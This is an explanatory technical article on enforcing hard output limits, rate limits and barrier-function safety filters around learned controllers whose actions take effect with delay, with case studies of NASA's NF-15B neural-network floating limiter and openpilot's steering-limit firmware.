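# Hard Output Limits on Learned Controllers Whose Actions Take Effect with Delay

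## What a limit on a controller's output does when actions arrive late

A controller reads measurements from a physical system and sends commands that steer it. A learned controller, or policy, is usually a neural network, and its mapping from measurements to commands comes from data or experience instead of an engineer's equations. It can steer a car or dose insulin well for months and then, on an input unlike those in its training, produce a command that is far too large or too far from the previous one. Inspecting the network can rarely rule this out, so engineers put separate software between the controller and the machinery to enforce hard limits.

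In the control loop, the learned controller proposes a command. A safety filter passes the command if it is safe and otherwise changes it, usually as little as possible. An actuator (a motor, valve, pump or brake) turns the command into an angle, a flow or a force. The plant, which is the physical system under control, responds, and sensors measure the response before the loop starts again. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes safety filters as independent of the learned controller. That independence is most of their appeal, because a team can retrain the controller without redoing the safety argument, as long as the argument never relied on the controller.

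Delay makes the filter's job harder because when the filter checks a new command, earlier ones have not finished taking effect and can't be cancelled. Brake pressure takes time to build, and injected insulin keeps acting for hours. The controller itself can add to the delay. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes a policy that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a batch of actions, which the robot then carries out 20 milliseconds apart. The first action is based on a measurement 100 milliseconds old, the next on one 120 milliseconds old, and so on. One robot policy in the survey, π0, commits to as much as 0.8 seconds of motion before it plans again.

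### Command, delivered value and plant quantity

A limit on a controller's output can apply to the command, the delivered value, or the plant quantity. For an aircraft's elevator, the command is the angle the computer specifies, the delivered value is the angle the surface actually takes, and the plant quantity is what the designer ultimately cares about, such as the angle at which the wing meets the air.

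The simplest limiter is a clamp, which replaces any command above a maximum with the maximum and any command below a minimum with the minimum. This guarantees that every command sent is within the limits, whatever network produced it and however long it takes to act, because the computer applies the clamp before sending the command.

Whether the delivered value stays inside the same limits depends on the actuator. One that merely repeats each command half a second late delivers old commands, all of which went through the clamp. One that glides toward the command without passing it is also harmless. Many actuators, though, have inertia and behave like a weight on a spring with some friction. Engineers describe the friction by a damping ratio $\zeta$, and for $\zeta$ below 1 the response to a sudden step overshoots by a fraction

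$$e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}.$$

For $\zeta = 0.5$, the overshoot is about 0.16 of the step. A command that steps from 0 to a clamp limit of 10 degrees can therefore move the surface to 11.6 degrees. If the command swings from −10 to +10, the step is twice as large and the surface peaks at about 13.3 degrees.

A network link between computer and actuator can also make the applied action differ from the commanded one. *Mind the Execution Gap* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the applied action as a function of every command so far and the state of the link: what has arrived, what is late, and what is in the buffer. Suppose a limiter lets the command rise by at most 1 per step, the computer sends 1, 2, 3, 4, and the link loses the 2 and the 3. An actuator that holds its last value then applies 1, 1, 1, 4. Every value is within the amplitude limits, but the final jump is three times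 what the limiter allowed. Wen and colleagues also tested TD-MPC2, a learned controller that plans using its own learned model of the world, on simulated walking and hopping bodies. Without retraining, it earned about 0.3 of its normal reward under random delay.

The plant quantity is the hardest to keep within its limit, and it can exceed that limit even without delay. In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) simulated an aircraft with four control surfaces that respond to commands immediately. They limited the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, to 0.24 radians, then deliberately asked the autopilot for 0.39. In one run, a clamp only limited the size and speed of the surface commands. In the other, a safety filter also monitored the angle of attack. Both runs stayed within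 every command limit, but the angle of attack reached about 0.412 radians without the filter. With the filter, it stayed under 0.24 at every recorded sample. The clamp fails because a surface command changes the pitch acceleration, which accumulates into pitch rate and then into angle, so a long series of commands within their limits can still push the angle past its own. Autenrieb and colleagues leave the question of how well real actuators track their commands to a separate analysis.

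### Two limits, one interval

An amplitude limit sets the largest and smallest value a command may take, $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$. A rate limit $r$ sets how much the command may change per unit of time. If the computer sends a command every $T$ seconds and the last one was $u_{\text{prev}}$, the two limits merge into one interval for the next command:

$$\max(u_{\min},\; u_{\text{prev}} - rT)\;\le\; u \;\le\; \min(u_{\max},\; u_{\text{prev}} + rT).$$

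In the aircraft simulation, the surfaces could move up to 0.50 radians either way, at up to 2.0 radians per second, with a command every 0.01 seconds. Each command could therefore differ from the last by at most 0.02 radians. After a command of 0.49 radians, the next had to lie between 0.47 and 0.50.

Two details of this formula cause trouble in practice. The first is that $u_{\text{prev}}$ has to be the last command the limiter sent, not the one the network proposed. If the network jumps from 0 to 0.3 and the limiter sends 0.02, an interval centred on 0.3 would let the next command jump to 0.32. The second is that the interval can be empty. It always contains $u_{\text{prev}}$ while the limits stay fixed, but designers often tighten limits as conditions change, for example with speed. If $u_{\max}$ drops to 0.40 when the last command was 0.49, the interval would have to run from 0.47 down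 to 0.40. Control engineers call limits infeasible when no command satisfies all of them, and a designer who tightens limits during operation has to decide beforehand which one to relax in that case.

A rate limit also adds delay. The simulated surfaces take 25 steps, a quarter of a second, to go from neutral to full deflection, and this slows emergency corrections as much as the network's mistakes. Even so, a rate limit is the easiest protection to add, and NASA's engineers relied on limits of their own when they let a neural network influence the flight commands of an F-15.

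### Dead time, lag and rate limiting

Engineers use "delay" for at least three kinds of behaviour. With dead time, a command has no effect for a fixed period and then has its full effect. With lag, the delivered value starts to move at once and gradually slows down, at a pace set by a time constant. With rate limiting, the value also starts to move at once but changes at a fixed maximum rate.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes fully, with a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a brake lag whose time constant is 0.5 seconds. The deceleration and time constant come from the simulations in *Lag-Compensating Control Barrier Functions for Feasible Safety-critical Control*, by Chen, Molnar and Orosz. If the brakes responded instantly, the car would stop in $v^2/2a = 400/16 = 25$ metres.

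With 0.5 seconds of dead time, the car travels $20 \times 0.5 = 10$ metres at full speed before it starts braking, then takes another 25 metres to stop, for a total of 35 metres.

With a lag of 0.5 seconds instead of the dead time, the deceleration after $t$ seconds is $8(1-e^{-2t})$, so the speed is $20 - 8t + 4(1-e^{-2t})$. The speed reaches zero just before $t = 3$. Integrating the speed up to that moment gives a stopping distance of $24t - 4t^2 - 2(1-e^{-2t})$, or about 34.0 metres.

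If the braking builds at 8 m/s³, it takes one second to reach full strength. In that second the car loses 4 m/s and covers $20 - 8/6 = 18.7$ metres. It needs another $256/16 = 16$ metres to stop from 16 m/s, for a total of about 34.7 metres. If the dead time comes before this slow build-up, the car first rolls 10 metres, which raises the total to about 44.7 metres.

Each effect alone gives almost the same stopping distance, partly because the numbers happen to make the braking arrive half a second late on average in each case. An engineer who timed one emergency stop could not tell which kind of delay the car has, but a gentler stop would reveal the difference.

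| Brake | Deceleration 0.25 s after an order for 8 m/s² | Stopping distance at 8 m/s² | Stopping distance at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8.0 m/s² | 25.0 m | 100.0 m |
| Dead time 0.5 s | 0 | 35.0 m | 110.0 m |
| Lag 0.5 s | 3.1 m/s² | 34.0 m | 109.8 m |
| Builds at 8 m/s³ | 2.0 m/s² | 34.7 m | 102.5 m |
| Dead time and slow build-up | 0 | 44.7 m | 112.5 m |

At 2 m/s² the rate limit adds only 2.5 metres, because a small change takes little time to complete, while dead time and lag still add about 10 metres. Dead time and lag differ in how the brake responds when the controller cancels a command. Suppose the controller commands full braking and cancels the command 0.2 seconds later. The brake with lag has reached about 2.6 m/s² and begins to release immediately. The brake with dead time has not yet moved. It will brake at full force for 0.2 seconds, starting 0.3 seconds after the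 cancellation, and no new command can prevent this.

### Pending commands belong to the state

The state of a plant is the list of numbers that, together with future commands, determines what the plant will do. Position and speed are enough for a car with a perfect brake, but not for a car with dead time.

When actions arrive late, a filter whose only inputs are position and speed cannot always give the right answer, because the outcome also depends on pending commands, which have been sent but are not yet in effect. For example, two cars are each travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres away. Each has 0.5 seconds of dead time and sends a brake command every 0.1 seconds, so each has five pending commands. In the first car, all five order full braking. It starts braking at once and, if the controller keeps ordering full braking, stops after 25 metres. In the second car,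 all five order no braking. Even if its controller orders full braking now, the car needs 35 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The filter gives the same answer for both cars because their positions and speeds are the same.

The cure is to extend the state by the queue. For a dead time of $k$ steps,

$$z_t = (x_t,\; u_{t-k},\; \dots,\; u_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the ordinary state. At each step the oldest command in the queue acts on the plant, the others move up one place and the new command joins at the end. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, gives the reason in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from a reward. Nearly all of its algorithms assume the Markov property: the next state depends only on the present state and the present action. Dead time breaks the assumption,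 because the next state depends on an action from $k$ steps ago. Once the past actions are in the state, it holds again. Late measurements yield to the same trick, as *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) sets out: combine the last state the agent observed with the actions it has taken since, and infer the present state from the two.

The queue adds only a few inputs to a controller that handles continuous numbers, but it greatly multiplies the number of states for methods that list every possible state. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) writes the extended state space as $\mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A}^{\Delta}$, the set of states times the set of actions to the power of the delay. With nine brake levels and five steps of delay, each combination of position and speed splits into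 $9^5 = 59{,}049$ cases. Lag requires only one extra number, the delivered value, because it captures the effect of all past commands. Chen and colleagues add this number to the state. One extra number also suffices for a rate-limited actuator.

A controller needs more than the queue as an input. Wen and colleagues gave TD-MPC2 the action currently in force, or the contents of the actuator's buffer, but neither was enough to restore its performance. Giving it the exact sequence of actions that would reach the body did help, but only when the planner ran that sequence through its model of the future. Using the sequence to re-score finished plans did not help. The analogous tool for a filter is a predictor, which computes the state when a new command will take effect, so that the filter can check the command against that state.

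### Safe sets and the basic barrier filter

A system that respects a limit now may still break it a second later. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that is inside its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it. The filter therefore has to protect a safe set, which is smaller than the set of all states that break no rule and which the system can always avoid leaving. Schoellig and colleagues call a set forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it, and control invariant if every state in it has at least one permitted command that keeps the system inside.

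A control barrier function (CBF) turns this into a test on a single command. It is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. The filter lets $h$ fall, but only at a restricted rate. In continuous time the condition is $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, so that at the edge of the set $h$ may not fall at all. For a computer that acts in steps, with $f(x,u)$ as the model's prediction of the next state, the condition and the filter built on it are

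$$u^\star = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(f(x,u)) - h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is what the network proposed. The result is the permitted command closest to the proposal. If the proposal passes the test, it goes through untouched.

For the braking car, a natural choice is $h = d - v^2/16$, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $h$ is the distance that would remain after a full stop with a perfect brake. At 20 m/s and 30 metres, $h = 30 - 25 = 5$. Let $\alpha(h) = s\,h$, so that $h$ may lose at most a share $s$ of its value in each 0.1-second step. If the network's output is to coast, $h$ will be 3 at the next step, which is just allowed with $s = 0.4$. With $s = 0.2$, the next value has to be at least 4, which requires braking at about 4.0 m/s² or more. With $s = 0.1$, the minimum is about 6.0 m/s². *Tunable Real-Time Safety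 Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise explains that at $s = 1$ the filter only checks that the next state is still in the set, and that as $s$ shrinks toward zero it intervenes earlier and more gently.

With the brake that builds at 8 m/s³, starting from zero braking, the next command can be at most 0.8 m/s², but the filter with $s = 0.2$ requires 4.0 m/s², so no command satisfies both. Clamping the filter's output to 0.8 would restore the rate limit but violate the safety condition without warning, so both constraints belong in one calculation. Autenrieb and colleagues combine them and add a feasibility test, which compares what the safety condition requires with the most that the actuators can contribute within their interval. If the requirement is larger, the filter at least reports that it has no safe answer instead of treating the failure as a numerical error.

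The report comes too late for this car, which needs 34.7 metres to stop with the slow brake and has only 30. It was already unable to stop in time when $h$ was 5, a value that appeared safe because the formula for $h$ was based on a faster brake. A dead time of 0.5 seconds causes the same problem less visibly, because the new command does not affect the state one step ahead and the test therefore cannot tell safe commands from unsafe ones. Under lag, the command also drops out of $\dot h$, so the filter passes whatever the network proposes, and barrier functions must account for the lag to be useful. Gao and colleagues state that the guarantee requires a safe starting state, a valid barrier, correct dynamics, available commands and consistent timing, and that it does not automatically extend to delayed execution.

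### Why training does not replace the check

A filter like this needs a model of the plant, and it can be wrong in the ways just described. One alternative is to train the policy to respect the limits and leave the filter out.

The usual method for this rewards the policy for its task while keeping the expected total violation under a budget. This limits only the average, so with a budget of one violation per episode, a policy that commits none in 99 episodes and 100 in the next is within budget. Schoellig and colleagues say that such formulations replace strict guarantees with ones that hold only on average. In their comparison of methods, reinforcement learning without a model of the plant has no guarantee of its own.

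In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to cross a grid on which it could slip into lava. Without a shield, a filter that picks from a finite set of actions, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. Agents with a shield broke it only a few times. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies for simulated diabetes care that had met their constraints in training often broke them on new patients.

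The best counterevidence is *CBF-RL* (2025), which shows that careful training can build a good deal of caution into a network. It trained policies to reach a goal among obstacles, some with a barrier filter, some with a reward for staying safe, and some with both. Policies trained with both could still reach the goal after the researchers removed the filter, even under randomised conditions. Policies trained with only the filter did markedly worse without it, presumably because they had never had to avoid obstacles themselves.

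Training cannot guarantee anything about the next command, and test runs give only a statistical bound on the failure rate. Gao and colleagues calculate that 50 trials without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 5.8%. The same formula gives about 0.3% for a thousand trials without failure, and these bounds apply only to conditions like those in the test. The interval for the next command is calculated arithmetically, so it holds every time. Delay strengthens the case for this runtime check because late action alone can cause overshoot and violations in a policy that otherwise performs acceptably. Alves Neto compares policies that include past actions in their state, use memory, use a predictor or are trained on random delays, and does not credit any of them with a safety guarantee. For safety-critical plants, he recommends a policy that accounts for the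 delay, followed by a filter.

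## NASA's F-15: limiting a neural network's flight commands

In early 2006, NASA pilots in California flew an F-15 with a neural network that continued to learn during the flight. The project, the Intelligent Flight Control System, aimed to help pilots keep control after a control surface jams or the aircraft is damaged. Engineers could not test the exact program on the ground that would run in the air, because the network's weights, the numbers that turn its inputs into an output, changed as the aircraft manoeuvred. NASA therefore limited the network's output in the flight computers. The limits had to allow the large, fast corrections that a damaged aircraft needs and still stop equally fast mistakes.

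### A learning network on a single processor

The aircraft, the NF-15B, was a heavily modified early F-15B with canards, which are small movable surfaces ahead of the wing. Most of its pitch and roll control came from the stabilators, the movable horizontal surfaces at the tail. The flight computers had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a separate research processor with no backup. According to *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009), this design kept the hardware and software simple but increased the risk.

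The control system also worked without the network. A reference model computed how an aircraft with good handling would respond to the pilot's stick. The controller then used a simplified model of the F-15 to calculate the surface positions that would produce that response, and ordinary feedback corrected the remaining error. When a stabilator jams, the simplified model is wrong and the error grows. The network was meant to learn an extra correction, which the flight computers added to the commanded angular acceleration, in degrees per second squared.

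Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe a very simple network. It multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results, with seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. Every 0.0125 seconds it changed its weights $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -G\,\big(U_{\text{err}}\,B_a + L\,|U_{\text{err}}|\,W\big)\,dt,$$

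where $U_{\text{err}}$ measures how far the aircraft is from the reference model, $B_a$ holds the inputs, $G$ sets the speed of learning and $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero. The weights had upper and lower limits. The network also had dead zones, which switched learning off while errors were small. To set them, the engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and took 120% of the errors they observed.

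These restrictions did not make the network predictable. In a later series of flights, the team made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards responded to the angle of attack. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that some weights were still changing after a full set of standard manoeuvres. When the pilot repeated the last manoeuvre, these weights changed again and one reached its limit.

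### A monitor that tripped too late

The engineers worried most about a hardover, a command that rapidly drives a control surface a long way and holds it there. With only one processor, no second copy could outvote a faulty command. The pilot also required that, if the network disengaged, the aircraft depart from trimmed flight by no more than 0.5 g sideways or 2 g in the normal direction, which is roughly up and down through the cockpit floor.

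The first safeguard monitored the aircraft's angle of attack, rotation rates, accelerations, speed, altitude and several other quantities. If any of them left its permitted range, the flight computers switched the network off and returned to the conventional control laws.

Larson and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation with a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a second run, the hardover was in roll, and the monitor never tripped because the lateral acceleration stayed below its threshold. The engineers considered both responses unacceptable.

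Most of the g-force comes from the angle of attack, which builds up gradually in response to the surface commands, as in the aircraft simulation described earlier. At 6 g the nose was still rising quickly. After the bad command causing this rotation was removed, the conventional control laws still had to stop the rotation, and the g-force kept growing while they did.

A lower threshold would trip earlier, but the monitor had to let the pilot fly the 4 g turns in the flight programme. A g-meter alone can't distinguish a deliberate 4 g turn from a hardover on its way to 10 g. A monitor could in principle predict the peak from the pitch rate and surface positions, but the team instead moved the check to the network's command, where a hardover is visible before the aircraft responds.

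### The floating limiter

Researchers at West Virginia University worked on the new monitor with NASA. In *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) first considered 36 signals, half based on the aircraft's tracking errors and half on the network. Their simulations suggested that none was redundant. In one failure the network's output triggered the alarm while the sum of its weights looked normal, and in another the reverse happened. They still cut the list to six signals (the tracking error and the network output on each of the three axes) because a simpler monitor is easier to validate. This slowed detection, and tighter settings could recover some of the lost speed but would cause more false alarms.

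The result, called the floating limiter, places a window around the network's command. Inside the window the command may change as fast as it likes. The window follows the command, but slowly. If $s_n$ is the command at step $n$, $\Delta$ the distance from the command to either edge, $R_d$ the drift rate and $T$ the length of a step, the upper and lower edges are

$$UB_n = \min(s_n + \Delta,\; UB_{n-1} + R_d T), \qquad LB_n = \max(s_n - \Delta,\; LB_{n-1} - R_d T).$$

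(The 2004 document prints $UB_{n-1}$ in the second formula as well, evidently by mistake.) The edge ahead of a moving command can move away only at the drift rate, while the edge behind it follows immediately. A command that has jumped to the top of its window can therefore fall back only $\Delta$, rather than $2\Delta$.

For pitch, NASA set $\Delta$ to 52 degrees per second squared. Suppose the network's command has been near zero, so the window runs from −52 to +52, and a fault makes the command jump to 250. The limiter sends 52. The window's upper edge then rises by only 1 degree per second squared each second, which puts a very strict rate limit on the command. At the moment the command hits the limit, the flight computers also start a persistence counter and signal the network to stop learning. If the command returns to the window within 0.10 seconds, the counter resets to zero and the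 flight continues as before. Otherwise, the flight computers disengage the network and return to the conventional control laws.

In those 0.10 seconds, a correction of 52 degrees per second squared can change the pitch rate by at most 5.2 degrees per second, if the aircraft follows the command perfectly. Without the limit, the command could have changed it by 25 degrees per second. The clamp and the counter run in the redundant flight computers, so this protection works even if the faulty research processor fails to respond to the signal to stop learning.

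The formulas also require $s_n$ to be the command after clamping, for the same reason that an ordinary rate limiter must measure from the last command it sent. If $s_n$ were the raw value of 250, the lower edge would jump to 198 while the upper edge was still at 52, and no command would satisfy both.

The floating limiter distinguishes a legitimate correction from a fault by how long the command keeps moving in one direction. An ordinary rate limit, like the one in the combined interval described earlier, could not do this. If it allowed a correction of 52 in a single step of 0.0125 seconds, it would also allow another 52 in the next step, and the fault would reach 250 in five steps. A rate limit as slow as the drift would hold the fault back but would also spread a legitimate correction of 52 over 52 seconds.

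A fault that grows slowly can pass through because the window can keep up with it. An outer range limit therefore disengages the network when the command becomes too large, however fast it changes.

NASA needed different settings at different times. Before a failure the network should have little to do, so the limiter can be strict. Just after a failure the network has to make large changes, and once the aircraft has settled it may need to hold a large correction permanently. The engineers therefore used three sets of drift rates: one before the failure, one for the first three seconds after it and one for the rest of the flight with the failure. These are the values for a stabilator locked at its trim position, the angle that keeps the aircraft in steady flight:

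| Setting | Pitch | Roll | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from command to window edge (deg/s²) | 52 | 200 | 0.10 |
| Drift rate before the failure (deg/s³) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Drift rate for 3 s after the failure (deg/s³) | 50 | 150 | 0.03 |
| Drift rate after that (deg/s³) | 90 | 500 | 0.01 |
| Outer range limit (deg/s²) | 300 | 775 | 0.2 |
| Time at the edge before disengagement (s) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

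The later settings are much looser. At 500 degrees per second cubed, the roll window can move from zero to the outer range limit in about 1.6 seconds, so a wrong roll command that grows at that rate is not limited until it reaches 775 degrees per second squared.

Switching between the sets also requires knowing that a failure has occurred and what kind it is, since the drift rates varied with the type and size of the failure. This was easy in these tests because the flight computers themselves froze the stabilator or altered the canards when the pilot selected a failure. An aircraft with real damage would need a separate system to detect it and choose the settings, and that system could be wrong or late.

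The counter resets so that a brief disturbance does not disengage the network, but this leaves another gap. A smooth oscillation at more than five cycles per second stays at either edge of the pitch window for less than 0.10 seconds at a time. By the logic of the 2004 design, such an oscillation could continue without tripping the counter, although the limiter would reduce its size.

### Simulated hardovers and real flights

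The engineers used NASA's simulator to tune the settings to three requirements. Two were the pilot's limits of 0.5 g and 2 g. The third was that the load on every monitored part of the airframe stay below 80% of the design limit load, the largest load the designers expect the structure to carry in service. The remaining 20% allowed for errors in the load model and uncertainty about the learning algorithm.

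They ran the simulated aircraft through rolls, 4 g turns and rolling manoeuvres at 3 g. They inserted one hardover per run, half a second later each time until the end of the manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 runs. The timing matters because the same bad command does more damage when the aircraft is already turning hard than in level flight.

In one level-flight example, Larson and colleagues reversed and halved the canards' usual movement, then inserted a hardover ten seconds later. Without the floating limiter, normal acceleration peaked at 11 g, lateral acceleration peaked at 2.5 g, and predicted loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit. With the limiter, the acceleration peaks were about 2.5 g and less than 0.25 g, and the loads stayed well below 80% of the design limit. When a stabilator was locked at trim instead, the limiter reduced peak normal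 acceleration from 8.5 g to about 2.5 g. Since level flight is 1 g, a peak of 2.5 g is 1.5 g from trim and meets the pilot's requirement.

If a hardover pushed any load above 80%, the team normally did not fly that test condition. But if further analysis suggested that the simulation's pre-programmed stick movements had contributed to the high load, they reran the simulation with stick movements recorded from a pilot, and flew the condition if the loads then stayed within 80%.

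In a few simulated cases, the limiter also disengaged the network when it shouldn't have, either within a few steps of switching on or in the middle of a manoeuvre, usually because of the pitch limit. This happened with the most severe stabilator and canard failures, when a pilot would most want the network's help. Using recorded pilot inputs solved this problem too, because a person, unlike a fixed script, adjusts to an unstable aircraft. This made the test more realistic and was a reasonable correction, but it means that avoiding false disengagements depends partly on how the pilot flies. Larson and colleagues mention a similar restriction, that the pilot had to pull the stick back no faster than the limiter's drift rate, which still allowed steadily tightening turns.

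The engineers tested the floating limiter against many simulated faults, but all of the hardovers were simulated, and the limiter never had to stop one in flight in the tests they describe. They used flight data to check the simulator's accuracy. They recorded the pilot's inputs during a flight at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet with the left stabilator frozen, fed them into the simulator and compared its response with the aircraft's. The rotation rates and angles matched closely, and so did the network's outputs except for a very small yaw signal. This match in controlled flight is weak evidence of how the real aircraft would behave on its way to 11 g. It is better evidence for the simulated runs with the limiter, which stayed at accelerations that the pilots also reached in flight.

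### How a rate limit adds delay

A command at the edge of the floating limiter's window is rate-limited, and so is any control surface moving at its top speed. A rate limit delays a command that swings back and forth, and the length of the delay depends on the size of the swing.

Take a command that varies as $A\sin(\omega t)$, where $A$ is its amplitude and $\omega$ its frequency in radians per second. At its steepest it changes at a rate of $A\omega$. If the limiter allows only a much lower rate $R$, its output can't keep up and becomes a triangular wave that always rises or falls at $R$. It rises for half a period, or $\pi/\omega$ seconds, and so covers $\pi R/\omega$ from bottom to top and peaks at $\pi R/(2\omega)$. It turns around when it meets the original command, which by then is already on its way down. The command reaches that height at a phase angle

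$$\varphi = \arccos\!\left(\frac{\pi R}{2A\omega}\right)$$

after its own peak, so $\varphi$ is the lag. The formula holds when $R$ is less than about 0.54 of $A\omega$. With a higher limit, the output follows the command exactly for part of each cycle and the lag is smaller.

If $R$ is half of $A\omega$, the lag is about 38 degrees. At one cycle per second that is 0.11 seconds, although nothing in the system has dead time. The swing also shrinks. Control engineers usually judge stability by the sine wave that best fits the output, and its amplitude here is $4R/(\pi A\omega)$ times the original, or 64%.

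Whether an aircraft can tolerate this depends on its stability margins, which are the extra lag or the change in response strength that would just make the control loop unstable. Bosworth measured them in flight with the canards altered to three times the severity of the simulated case above. The pitch loop could tolerate 17 more degrees of lag or a loss of about 18% in strength with the network off, and 46 degrees or about 44% with it on. If the stabilators had been moving at half the rate the controller demanded, they would have added 38 degrees of lag and reduced strength by 36%. Both changes would have exceeded the margins with the network off. They would have been within the margins with it on, but with little to spare, since each margin assumes that the other quantity hasn't changed. The comparison is rough because the margins apply at particular frequencies, but it indicates how much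 stability a rate limit can use up.

A pilot can make the delay worse by moving the stick further, which is the natural reaction when the aircraft responds late and weakly. Doubling $A$ in the example raises the lag from 38 to 67 degrees, which is 0.19 seconds at one cycle per second. The pilot's next correction then takes effect even later and can push the aircraft in the direction it is already moving. Engineers call the result a pilot-induced oscillation. Rate limits contributed to such oscillations in the accidents of two new fighters in the 1990s, the Swedish Gripen and the American YF-22. Moving the stick further doesn't lengthen dead time, which delays large and small commands equally.

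*Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems* extends the calculation to actuators that also have an acceleration limit, and derives the conditions for jump resonance, in which a small change in the input suddenly makes the oscillation much larger. One remedy is a limiter that reverses its output soon after the command reverses, even if the output hasn't yet caught up with the command. This leaves a small difference between the two that has to be corrected later. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports simulations in which limiters that compensate for the lag removed much of it, with only a small temporary offset after rapid reversals.

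The floating limiter avoids most of the delay in normal operation, because small, fast corrections stay inside the window and pass through unchanged. The delay appears only when a command reaches the edge of the window, and soon afterward either the command moves back inside or the network loses its connection to the controls.

### Learning while a limit is active

A limit can also cause a network that learns in flight to learn the wrong weights. Suppose the reference model specifies a pitch acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared, but the limits allow only 6. After half a second, the aircraft's pitch rate is 2 degrees per second behind the reference. The learning rule uses only the error, not its cause, so the weights change as if the aircraft had become less responsive. The network then commands more acceleration, which the limit also blocks, and the error continues to grow. When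 the limit no longer applies, the weights are too large and the aircraft overshoots.

The signal to stop learning at the edge of the floating limiter's window prevents this, but it stops all learning, including any the aircraft needs because of real damage.

The 2006 flights showed what can happen when the network fails to adapt, although the cause was a dead zone and not the floating limiter. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft while the flight computers held one stabilator still. They generally found that pitch response improved with the network on. But one of them ran into a roll oscillation in two of his three tests and rated the aircraft's roll control 7 on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which ratings below 4 are good. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to a weight that fed roll signals into the pitch correction. In their model of the aircraft, increasing one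 of the roll weights restored a normal response. The network hadn't done this because the roll errors were too small to leave the dead zone, even during the oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend a smaller dead zone but caution that it must not make the network too sensitive.

Pseudo-control hedging is a way to keep learning while a limit is active. The pseudo-control $\nu$ is the acceleration that the controller requests. From the actual or estimated position of the actuators, the system calculates the acceleration $\hat\nu$ that they can produce at that moment. The difference, $\nu_h = \nu - \hat\nu$, is the hedge, and the reference model subtracts it from its own acceleration:

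$$\dot q_{\text{ref}} = \nu_{\text{ref}} - \nu_h,$$

where $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the pitch rate that the aircraft should follow and $\nu_{\text{ref}}$ is the acceleration that the reference model would otherwise have. In the example the hedge is 4, so the reference also accelerates at 6 and the limit creates no error. If a jammed surface makes the aircraft accelerate at only 5 when the calculation predicts 6, that error remains and the network can learn from it.

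The patent *Method and Apparatus for an Adaptive Control System* applies the idea to limits on both the position and the speed of an actuator. *Neural network adaptive control of systems with input saturation* proves that all signals stay bounded for a network with one hidden layer. It also states that the method needs estimates of the actuator positions, though the learning can correct for errors in them. Napolitano and colleagues included hedging in their F-15 simulator and suggested using the size of the hedge to warn of abnormal control surface behavior.

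Later researchers developed the idea in two directions. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, in *Pseudo Control Hedging and its Application for Safe Flight Envelope Protection*, use the adjusted reference model as a first layer of protection against commands the aircraft can't carry out. Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate*, change the learning law to account for magnitude and rate limits, and add a filter to the control path to handle the rate limit.

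Hedging lowers the target to what the actuators can deliver, so the aircraft responds more slowly than the pilot commanded. It adds no control power, so an unstable aircraft can still diverge when a control surface is at its limit. Hedging also depends on the timing of the estimate of delivered acceleration. If the calculation omits an actuator's dead time, the hedge compares the new request with the wrong delivered acceleration, and part of the delay ends up in the error from which the network learns.

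## openpilot: fixed steering limits around a driving neural network

openpilot is open-source software from the company comma.ai that steers, accelerates and brakes an ordinary car. It runs on a small device with cameras on the windscreen and replaces the car's own lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. About 20,000 people were using it in 2025. It is a level 2 system, which means that the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when the software makes a mistake. On the F-15, conventional control laws took over from a faulty network. In openpilot the driver takes over, so comma.ai bases its limits on how long a person needs to react.

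### A network that plans and firmware that checks

A neural network processes camera images 20 times a second and plans where the car should go. Conventional control software turns this plan into steering commands and sends them over the CAN bus, the network that connects the computers inside a car. A separate microcontroller, the panda, sits between the device running this software and the bus. *Welcome to panda* explains that comma.ai compiles safety logic for each vehicle into the panda's firmware. That logic comes from opendbc, the company's library for communicating with cars.

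The panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing until the software selects a safety mode. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai describes a variable, `controls_allowed`, that determines whether control messages may pass. It becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or presses the brake pedal. When `controls_allowed` is true, the firmware also compares each steering message with the limits for that car.

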